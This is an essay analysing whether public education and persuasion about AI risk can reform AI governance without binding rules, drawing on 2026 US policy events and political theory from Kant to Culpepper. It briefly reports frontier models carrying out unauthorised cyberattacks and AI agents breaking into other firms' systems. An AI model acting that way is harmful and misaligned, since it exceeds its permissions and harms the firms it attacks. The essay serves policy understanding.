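# Can public education and persuasion about AI risk change governance without binding rules?

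## What the question asks

Public persuasion about AI risk means trying to change what people believe or want about the dangers of AI, through writing, teaching, media, debate or protest. Most people who do this hope for governance reform as well as a better-informed public. Governance reform here means a lasting change in how governments, outside bodies or the companies themselves oversee AI developers, whether in law or in company conduct. Some people think institutions will change once enough people understand a danger. Others think institutions change only under a binding lever, meaning something that can force a decision or compliance with one, such as a statute, a fine, a court order, a licence, a funding condition or a binding vote.

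The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would require these companies to undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that ignored such an order would be breaking the law. A voluntary commitment may cover the same audits, but it is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken. A company that drops the audits faces criticism and perhaps the loss of some customers or staff.

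By late 2026 the choice between voluntary arrangements and binding rules had become a practical one in the United States. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and that researchers, advocacy groups and even heads of AI companies were urging Congress to intervene. In September six technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who encourages industry "self-policing". Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They have many proposals for binding rules but have not agreed on which belong in a final law. A long fight over statutes in a divided government may be a poor use of this opportunity if voluntary arrangements work, but if they do not, the accord could divert public pressure that would otherwise have gone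 towards passing a law.

### Two readings of "without binding rules"

The phrase "without binding rules" can describe the persuaders or the reform. On the lawmaking reading, it describes the persuaders, who have no vote in a legislature and no power to fine or license anyone, so they try to get the people with those powers to use them. The resulting reform is a binding rule. On the voluntary reading, the phrase describes the reform, which consists of norms, shared standards and promises that companies keep without ever being compelled to.

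Votes on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, illustrate the lawmaking reading. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, report that voters favoured restrictions on data-centre development in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Campaigners could not refuse a building permit themselves, but voters could impose restrictions wherever a measure had legal force. The result counts as a yes on the lawmaking reading, but it is not evidence for the voluntary one, because nobody was relying on the builders' goodwill. It is unclear how much the campaigners contributed, since residents who expected higher electricity bills may have needed little persuading.

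The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the executives signed in September, gives the opposite result. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of this is law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The leaders of several large technology firms, including Microsoft, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the signatories nevertheless carry out all four layers for years, the answer is yes on the voluntary reading, but on the lawmaking reading the campaign has so far failed, because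 no legislature has acted.

Even so, the accord would be an imperfect test of norms. It states that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a company that expects a law has reason to behave well in the hope of softening or forestalling it. Its good conduct would therefore be weaker evidence for the power of norms than if no law were in prospect.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an unusually specific account of how norms might spread without compulsion, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. Some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down. Those firms then take an interest in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.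 His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which outsiders cannot easily check. The mechanism also depends on a kind of pressure, so the voluntary reading requires only that nobody can compel companies, not that they act from conviction alone.

Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger. By that standard, voluntary reform would fall short even if most companies kept most of their promises. Critics cited in ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* doubt that Amodei is arguing against his company's interest, because tighter rules could restrict competition and give established developers more influence over the standards.

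### From a message to a changed institution

A message has to pass through several steps before an institution changes, and different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People meet the message | Data on media coverage and online searches |
| Belief | They come to think the risk real, or larger than they had thought | Experiments on messages and schooling |
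| Policy preference | They favour some remedy | The same experiments; opinion surveys |
| Salience or action | They rank the issue above others, or vote, donate or protest over it | Surveys that rank issues; the 2026 elections |
| Official attention | Legislators, regulators or their staff take the matter up | Experiments on officials; the record of hearings and bills after warnings and incidents |
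| Adopted rule | A law passes, or a company adopts a policy | Statistical studies of opinion and policy; past technologies; AI legislation |
| Compliance | Companies do what the rule requires | The record of company promises; past technologies with and without enforcement |

Experiments don't test whether a message reaches people, because participants agree to read it, whereas a citizen at home may never come across it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several years of prominent warnings, including open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can hear a warning without searching for it, so search data are a rough guide to exposure and a better guide to curiosity.

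People who believe AI is dangerous may still disagree about what to do. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys, mostly from 2023, and found broad support for regulating AI in the United States and Britain. They also found that people distrusted both technology companies and governments to regulate it well on their own, so someone can want regulation in general but oppose every available regulator.

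The effect of public preferences also depends on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions settle the outcome and public opinion has little influence. In their June 2025 surveys in five countries, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. AI seemed more salient to American voters by November 2026, when 56% said in an NBC News exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about losing control of AI from those worried about a local substation.

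Attention from officials can also fail to produce rules. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door forums on AI for senators. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data had support from both parties but failed during his tenure. Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for open hearings, partly blame the secrecy, which left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away.

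Evidence on one step cannot stand in for evidence on the whole chain. The seven steps are linked by six transitions. If each transition succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). These figures are invented, and real transitions are not independent, because a major incident can raise exposure, salience and official attention together. Even so, a well-run experiment that changes beliefs has tested only one of the six transitions.

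Not every reform passes through all the steps in order. A researcher can brief a senator whose voters have never heard of the problem. On the voluntary reading, company managers may take the place of officials entirely. The White House accord followed public warnings from company heads and incidents in which AI agents had broken into other firms' systems. It is hard to say what part, if any, wider public opinion played.

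### Existential risk and nearer harms

In this field, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nearer harms are those that people already experience or can easily imagine. They include job losses, damage to children (most gravely, the suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots) and local burdens such as data centres' use of electricity and water.

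Persuaders disagree about whether to talk about nearer harms or catastrophe. In their paper, Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, recommend leading with the nearer harms. They tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people, and those about existential risk the least, in every demographic group. They expect these everyday concerns to make AI as a whole more salient and so create "policy demand" for structural measures, including measures against catastrophe.

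That last expectation is the doubtful one, because people who mobilise over jobs may get a law that deals only with jobs. In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress, according to AP's summary, to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans in using the technology. Congress could do all of this without changing how frontier models are trained. Some rules, such as compulsory audits, would address both nearer harms and existential risk, but a campaign that succeeds on the former does not necessarily reduce the latter. Anyone who cites a campaign's success as evidence therefore has to specify which harm the resulting rule addresses.

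### Who the persuaders are

Researchers warn about AI and, increasingly, propose ways to oversee it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) to Russian roulette. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that more capable models are harder to oversee, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, ask for public hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, parents and independent scientists among the witnesses, and a clear timetable for legislation.

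Campaign groups tend to want more, and sooner. In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign with a seven-figure budget to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says the halt would give a slow Congress time to write good law.

Company leaders are an odd case, because they are also the people whose conduct is at issue. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks Congress for five things instead:

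- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block a model
- evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a markedly more capable model may help to build its successors
- a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards

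Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would put into law. A company that delays alone falls behind its rivals, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI makes the same complaint about competitive disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the measures would be perplexity, a gauge of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage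 as a reason for common standards. It calls on other leading developers to make the same commitment, which fits the voluntary reading more closely than Amodei's request does.

Unions approach AI as a matter of work and investment. "Data centers will be built," Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, says in Stanciuc (2026), *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*. Unlike the position of campaigners who want to stop construction, her statement suggests an interest in the terms on which it goes ahead. Unions also sometimes have a power that the other persuaders lack, since a collective agreement with an employer can be enforceable.

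These groups do not divide neatly into safety advocates and industry. When a draft of Anthropic's AI bill leaked in October 2026, some of the angriest reactions came from AI safety advocates, who argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas and co-sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligence, was also dissatisfied with the November essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. "Laws are better," he wrote in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*. Amodei was also asking for a law, but the two disagreed about what it should forbid.

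## Theories in which public understanding changes institutions

The hope that a better-informed public will produce better institutions is much older than AI. Philosophers who defended it mostly asked how public opinion could gain authority over rulers. Political scientists later asked why governments act on some problems and ignore others that are just as serious. Nearly all of these theories end with a decision by someone with the power to compel, so they fit the lawmaking reading better than the voluntary one. The main exception is a theory about how norms spread between states.

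### Kant and Mill on open argument

In *An Answer to the Question* (1784), Immanuel Kant described enlightenment as people's emergence from a self-imposed "minority", in which they let others think for them out of laziness or fear. He argued that individuals seldom escape this condition alone, but that a whole public is more likely to because a few independent thinkers will always encourage the rest to judge for themselves, provided the state leaves them free to publish.

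Kant wanted freedom only for what he called the public use of reason, meaning what a person writes as a scholar for the whole reading world. He called the use of reason in an official post "private", and there the person must obey. An officer must carry out an order but may then publish a criticism of it, and a citizen must pay a tax but may argue in print that it is unjust. An engineer who does her job at an AI company and publishes objections to its safety practices would be in much the same position, although Kant was thinking of the state and the church.

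Kant's account of how argument leads to reform is clearest in his example of a church whose creed has become doubtful. The existing order stays in force while its critics publish. Once enough people share the critics' view, they unite their voices, "even if not all of them", and submit a proposal to the crown. The king then protects the congregations that want a changed institution without hindering those that prefer the old one. The process therefore ends in a binding decision by the king.

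If Kant was right, reform should come slowly, after long public criticism, from rulers acting voluntarily. But a ruler who permits criticism can also stop permitting it. Frederick the Great, whose tolerance Kant praised, died in 1786. His successor's government tightened censorship two years later, and in 1794 it reprimanded Kant for his writing on religion. Frederick's policy did not bind his successor, just as a company's voluntary commitment does not bind new management.

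John Stuart Mill relied less on a tolerant ruler. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people's opinions are mostly sensible only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone isn't enough because "very few facts are able to tell their own story", so people have to argue about what they mean. Mill thought a belief deserves confidence when everyone has been invited to refute it and nobody has succeeded. He traced every improvement in modern Europe's thought and institutions to three periods when old authorities had lost their influence: the years after the Reformation, the later eighteenth century, and Germany in the time of Goethe and Fichte.

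If Mill is right, institutional improvements should cluster after periods of unusually free argument, and badly supported opinions should lose ground as a debate goes on. His historical evidence is thin, because he names three periods of free argument without checking what quieter periods produced. He also did not expect quick progress. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and said that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a favourable moment. This offers little reassurance about existential risk, because people cannot learn from an error that has killed them.

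Mill did not explain how better opinions change institutions, but he thought public opinion could compel people without a law. In England, he wrote, social stigma silenced unbelievers more effectively than the courts did. For people who depended on others' goodwill to earn a living, he considered being shut out of work as bad as prison, whereas those with secure incomes had little to fear. Mill objected to this pressure, but Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on a similar kind. Mill's exception applies here too, since a developer with ample funding and loyal customers can withstand a bad reputation.

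### Lippmann and Dewey on technical questions

Most voters cannot judge whether perplexity is a good measure of how reliably developers can monitor a model. The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought the same was true of almost every subject. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he observed that railways published their accounts, but only a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers read them because everyone else had other things to do. He argued that publishing more would not help, because nobody has time to follow every subject citizens are supposed to have an opinion on.

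Lippmann also thought that a public opinion differs in kind from a private decision. A farmer who decides to plant wheat can go and plant it, but after people vote, others decide what happens next. The public can only support or oppose those who govern, and it usually does so in a crisis, by looking for rough signs of which side is following a reasonable rule. Lippmann wanted education to help people recognise those signs. With AI, one such sign might be a company's refusal of an outside audit, which people could notice without understanding what the auditors would have tested.

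The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis. Schudson (2008) points out that the two men had no real exchange, although later writers often describe a debate between them. Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably and set out his own view in lectures, published as *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), to which Lippmann never responded.

Dewey thought experts should find out the facts and ordinary people should judge what those facts mean for their common concerns. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. He argued that experts who govern without hearing from the public become a class with interests of its own and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. He added that nobody could yet tell how well the public was able to judge, because secrecy and propaganda had kept the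 necessary facts from it. He valued majority rule largely for the discussion that has to come before the vote.

Lippmann would expect voters' knowledge of AI to stay shallow even after years of public education, the public to intervene mainly after incidents, and insiders to write the resulting rules. Dewey would expect people to reach sound judgements about AI's consequences if they have good information and a chance to discuss it, and he would expect officials who don't consult them to overlook harms.

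Dewey's argument works better for nearer harms than for existential risk. Residents know what has happened to their electricity bills since a data centre opened, but nobody has yet experienced a permanent loss of human control over the future. For that risk, the public depends on experts to say what the harm would be as well as how to remedy it. Dewey and Lippmann also both took elections for granted, and elections give the public a binding form of influence. Lippmann described voting as a substitute for fighting, in which the larger side wins without having to use force.

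### Habermas on influence and power

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between influencing a decision and having the power to make it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he divided democratic politics into two tracks. The informal track consists of citizens who discuss public affairs without authority to decide them, and the associations and movements that pass on their concerns. Because they are under no pressure to decide, they can explore problems freely and often notice them first. Habermas called this public sphere a "warning system with sensors" throughout society. The formal track, chiefly parliament, is worse at noticing problems but can make binding decisions.

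Habermas wrote that in the public sphere "actors can acquire only influence, not political power". To produce power, their influence has to affect the deliberations of an elected assembly and end in a formal decision. Flynn reconstructs this process in *Communicative Power in Habermas’s Theory of Democracy*. Citizens form shared convictions by giving each other reasons, a legislature turns those convictions into law, and the law gives officials the authority to carry them out. Habermas calls the force of the shared convictions communicative power and the force that officials exercise administrative power. Law has to connect the two because government departments and markets run largely on authority and money. They do not respond to moral argument alone, but a statute puts citizens' reasons into a form they can act on.

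Flynn finds this scheme ambiguous about where communicative power arises. In some passages, it arises wherever citizens reach agreement through argument, and it has at least the weak motivating force of good reasons. In others, it arises only within bodies that can make binding decisions, or in their dealings with an active public. This matters for the voluntary reading because public argument that persuades a company's managers has already exercised some power over them in the wider sense, but in the narrower sense it has had only influence, which they are free to ignore.

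Habermas was mainly describing the conditions under which law is legitimate, and he did not claim that real parliaments usually meet them. He contrasted communicative power with "social power", the ability of privileged interests to get their way. In a later speech, he acknowledged that the deliberative model appears to illustrate a widening gap between theories of how democracy should work and research on how it does work.

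Researchers can still test the theory by checking whether reasons first raised by the people affected appear in legislative debate and then in the text of the law. Where organised wealth decides, those reasons should disappear along the way. Schumer's closed forums fit the theory poorly because the public could not hear the arguments or answer them. The White House accord fits it even less well because Congress never voted on it.

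### Kingdon's windows and Downs's cycle

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examines why a legislature takes up a problem one year and not another, a question Habermas says little about. He based the book on 247 interviews carried out between 1976 and 1979, according to a SuperSummary study guide.

Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another:

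- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. A worrying statistic may prompt them, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and refine them, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream consists of the national mood, changes of government and pressure from organised interests, meaning firms, unions, associations and campaign groups with the staff and money to press their case continuously.

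When the streams meet, a policy window opens. A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, can then present it as a solution to the problem and win support. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework applies when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. When AI agents break into another firm's systems, some officials may see a gap in cybersecurity and others an early loss of control over AI. The interpretation that prevails affects which proposal officials see as the solution.

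Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist in advance. Many windows for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them. A campaign that raises alarm therefore also needs a workable bill.

If Kingdon is right, laws passed after an incident should mostly be proposals that predate it, and similar incidents should produce no laws where no proposal was ready or the government was hostile. Rising concern alone should achieve little. The theory is harder to test than these predictions suggest, because analysts usually can't tell that a policy window was open until someone has used it.

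Kingdon was explaining what happens before a decision, so he assumes that a government can make binding decisions and doesn't explain when it will. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate success, in which one idea beats its competitors and becomes formal policy. Schumer's forums drew attention to AI but didn't lead to formal policy.

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that public attention would last long enough to be useful. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interested groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged,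 feel threatened or get bored. Finally, another issue replaces the old one, which occasionally regains attention.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it doesn't hold the public's interest for long. AI meets the first two conditions reasonably well, because many people find it useful and far fewer have suffered serious harm from it. The third is less certain, because new incidents could keep the public interested for years.

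The usual reply is that a law passed while public attention is at its peak can outlast that attention. Downs himself said that programmes and agencies created while interest is high usually survive and often go on having some effect. If attention to AI collapses a year after a major incident, a company that made a promise to calm the public has less reason to keep it, but a statute remains in force until a legislative majority repeals it. The timing of a binding rule therefore matters more than the average level of public concern.

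Even a statute that survives may be weakly enforced. Legislators can cut an agency's budget, and the companies it regulates keep lobbying after most voters stop paying attention. Mancur Olson and Pepper Culpepper built their theories of politics on this kind of imbalance.

### Baumgartner and Jones on sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a burst of attention can change policy for decades. They observed that most policies hardly change from year to year. A small circle of officials, legislators and firms controls the subject, and outsiders don't interfere because nearly everyone shares a favourable "policy image", the common understanding of what the policy is about.

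Critics break this "policy monopoly" by spreading a different image of the issue and taking it to a new venue, which is another body with authority over it, such as a court, a rival committee or a state legislature. Politicians there are more willing to intervene once the image has worsened, and their intervention brings more critical coverage. A monopoly that has lasted for decades can collapse within a few years, as happened with American civilian nuclear power. New institutions then remain stable for another long period. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

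On this account, public persuasion can matter a great deal, but its effects are hard to predict. Years of campaigning may have no effect before a modest further effort appears to produce a large change. Baumgartner and Jones expect annual changes to government budgets, for example, to include many tiny ones, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain. They later found this pattern in US federal budgets. It is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but much weaker evidence about what causes the jumps, since wars and recessions could produce them too.

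A burst of attention can also favour the technology. When people are enthusiastic about a new technology, governments may set up bodies to promote it, and those bodies tend to last as well. Whether rising attention to AI counts as progress towards safety therefore depends on whether the public is worried or excited.

This theory relies on binding authority, because a new venue is useful to critics only if it has the power to decide. For AI in the United States, state legislatures are an obvious alternative to Congress. Federal preemption, which overrides state laws on the same matter, would remove that option.

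### Haas on expert communities

The public hardly appears in Peter Haas's theory in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a practical aim. Governments facing a technical question may be unsure what their options would lead to, or even where their own interests lie, so they turn to these specialists for advice. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their understanding of the problem becomes part of ordinary policy.

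Countries where such experts gained access should therefore act earlier and more firmly than otherwise similar countries, even if public opinion is the same. The experts' influence should weaken when they disagree. This is a problem for AI because researchers who all believe the technology is dangerous may still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what would prevent it. They would not yet form a single epistemic community by Haas's definition. Many leading specialists also work for the companies that governments would be regulating.

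Haas's theory explains state policies and agreements between states, so it still relies on governments using their authority, although nobody forces them to. It also implies that a short course for a few hundred officials might do more than a bestselling book. The public may still matter indirectly, since a government under no public pressure has less reason to ask for advice.

### Finnemore and Sikkink on the spread of norms

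Of these theories, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's comes closest to describing change without binding rules. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a shared standard of proper behaviour for a certain kind of actor, usually a state, and describes three stages by which norms spread. First, "norm entrepreneurs" work through an organisation to persuade some states to adopt the norm. Many norms stall here, but if enough states adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which other states join because they want to look legitimate and be well regarded. In the last stage, officials and professionals take the norm for granted and follow it without much thought.

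Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point seldom comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm's purpose would fail without them. If they are right, adoption should be slow at first and then fast, and later adopters should join with little campaigning at home. The second prediction is the better test, because companies that all expected the same law might also adopt a practice in quick succession, without any of them caring about a norm.

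Treaties and other formal rules often help a norm spread by making clear what counts as a violation, but Finnemore and Sikkink did not consider them necessary for a cascade. Women's suffrage began to spread rapidly before international rules required it, but each country still had to change its own election law to give women a legal right to vote.

In the AI version of the theory, a handful of frontier developers take the place of some two hundred states. Two or three companies might make up a third of the developers, so the tipping point could come quickly, and the six signatures on the White House accord might look like the start of a cascade. But nearly every developer may be critical because there are so few. A ban on landmines saves lives even if some armies ignore it, because the harm depends on how many armies use them. Amodei's warning about a single company backing out implies that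 the same isn't true of frontier AI.

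## Theories in which interests, incentives and enforceable rules decide

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act on a shared interest even when every member understands what is at stake. Persuaders often assume that recognising the interest is enough. Later theorists of collective action have explained political change more through lobbying, votes and penalties than through public knowledge.

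### Olson on who organises

When a group wins a favourable law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to win it. In a large group, one person's effort makes no noticeable difference to the result. A self-interested member will therefore leave the campaigning to others, who have the same reason not to campaign. Olson thought this was true even of a large group whose members all agreed on their goal and how to reach it. If he was right, persuaders could convince the entire public of their beliefs and preferred policy, and hardly anyone would act.

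Small groups find it easier to act together. In a dictionary entry on *collective action* (2008), Olson points out that a firm gets half the benefit of its own lobbying if it is one of two identical firms, a tenth if it is one of ten, and a millionth if it is one of a million. Two firms can also see what each other is doing and bargain over who pays.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 300 million people about $3.33 each, so that the total cost and the total saving are both $1 billion. Each firm then has 60 million times as much at stake as each citizen. If a firm can lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbying, it saves $20 million on average, so the lobbying is worthwhile even if the other four firms contribute nothing. Even a citizen who could decide the matter alone would gain only $3.33, hardly enough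 to justify the time it takes to write to a legislator. If the rule saved the public $10 billion, it would be worth ten times its cost, but each person's share would still be only about $33.

The firms have a milder version of the same problem. If another $10 million of lobbying would save the industry $30 million, each firm's share of the savings would be $6 million, so no firm would pay for the lobbying alone. Olson expected small groups to do less than would be best for the group as a whole, and the member with the most to gain to bear an unfair share of the cost.

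Some large groups do organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. The American Medical Association helped its members defend malpractice suits and gave them medical journals, and unions could often make membership a condition of employment. Their political power was a by-product of these activities. A campaign against existential risk can offer few such incentives, because its success would protect people whether or not they contributed.

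Olson's argument can apply to existential risk even though each person stands to lose far more than $3.33, because a large stake gives a self-interested person little reason to act if their effort barely changes the risk. A better objection is that Olson assumed people were self-interested, while many people who campaign about AI are trying to protect others. He acknowledged that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organisations. His argument therefore explains why most of the public doesn't campaign better than it predicts what a few thousand committed campaigners will do.

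### Stigler on regulation that serves the regulated

Even if a campaign overcomes these difficulties and wins a law, the industry may have shaped that law. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises better than consumers do (ProMarket, 2021).

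Stigler thought firms often wanted the state's power to compel more than its money, because they would have to share a subsidy with new rivals, whereas a licensing rule could keep rivals out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

He did not blame voters for letting this happen. Finding out about a policy takes time, and it isn't worth it if the policy costs each person very little. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gives each of them a reason to support a rival candidate, but wins few votes from the people each favour would have harmed slightly.

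Some of Stigler's best evidence came from state weight limits on trucks, which were taking business from American railways in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Railways and farmers evidently influenced the limits, and perhaps the public's interest in keeping heavy trucks off weak roads did too. Stigler's test of why states license some occupations earlier than others gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust.

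Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate the two. A later assessment in ProMarket argues that his most famous claim, that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and it is run mainly for their benefit, goes too far. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Safety rules can benefit the public on balance and still favour large firms, because small ones struggle with the cost of compliance. Peltzman's examples include the tests that American regulators require for new drugs and the 2010 banking reforms, after which many smaller banks left the market.

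Compulsory audits of frontier models could make catastrophe less likely, but they could also cost a new company a much larger share of its budget than they cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Some safety campaigners might accept this disadvantage to new companies, since a regulator can watch five developers more easily than fifty. But the passage of such a law would be ambiguous evidence for the power of public persuasion, because the largest developers may have wanted it too.

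Stigler also doubted that persuading officials would change how they regulated. Economists had long accused the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways and trucking, of favouring the railways. He thought this criticism wrongly suggested that the remedy was "to preach to the commissioners" or to those who appointed them. He argued that commissioners would behave differently only if their political support changed and their rewards no longer depended on serving the industry.

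### Schattschneider on widening a conflict

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already described one way to change that support. In his 1957 address *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, he imagined a dispute between Tom and Dick in which Harry intervenes. Any intervention by Harry changes the balance between Tom and Dick. People who expect to win a private dispute therefore try to keep it private, while those who are losing turn to the public authorities. For example, an engineer who loses an argument with her managers about safety tests can take it to a newspaper or a senator to try to change the outcome.

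This works only if someone outside the dispute has the power to intervene. Schattschneider called ample public power the greatest prerequisite for using conflict this way, and noted that an effective way to suppress an issue is to give no public body authority over it. Federal preemption would have much the same effect on state disputes over AI if Congress did not replace the state laws with a federal rule.

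Widening a conflict can also change what it is about. Schattschneider thought that a larger, unrelated conflict that took the public's attention was a greater threat to a cause than its direct opponents were. Opposition to data centres has brought many people into AI politics, but if it grows, it may draw attention away from the debate over control of frontier models. Schattschneider described his theory as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody could prove it, so it needs support from other evidence.

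### Culpepper on quiet politics

Some of that evidence comes from Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the rules on who may control companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan with the more public fights over executive pay. His main finding, stated in the last chapter, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

When voters ignore a subject, legislators defer to the firms that understand it. They may hand the question to a committee of experts, many of whom work for those firms or owe them their appointment. Journalists also rely on executives to explain technical matters. Culpepper thought managers got more of their influence from lobbying and this deference than from campaign donations, a different emphasis from Stigler's. If Culpepper is right, super PAC spending on AI may matter less than routinely explaining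 models to legislators' staff.

These advantages weaken once the public is watching. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull technical subject until the energy company Enron collapsed. Voters then became interested, which gave politicians a reason to stop deferring to the industry. Public attention matters a good deal in this theory, but it works because voters can remove politicians from office, which is a binding constraint on them.

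The theory also suggests, much as Lippmann would have expected, that a campaign could get a law passed after an incident but fail to shape most of its details. Developers could regain much of their influence once the debate turned to technical definitions.

A study by Mark A. Smith, reported in American Affairs, fits Culpepper's argument. Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Similarly, Olson wrote in 1965 that the National Association of Manufacturers, which also claimed to speak for business in general, had failed to stop measures it opposed. But business as a whole tends to unite on subjects that voters already care about, so Smith's result is a poor guide to what happens when five developers lobby over a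 technical rule.

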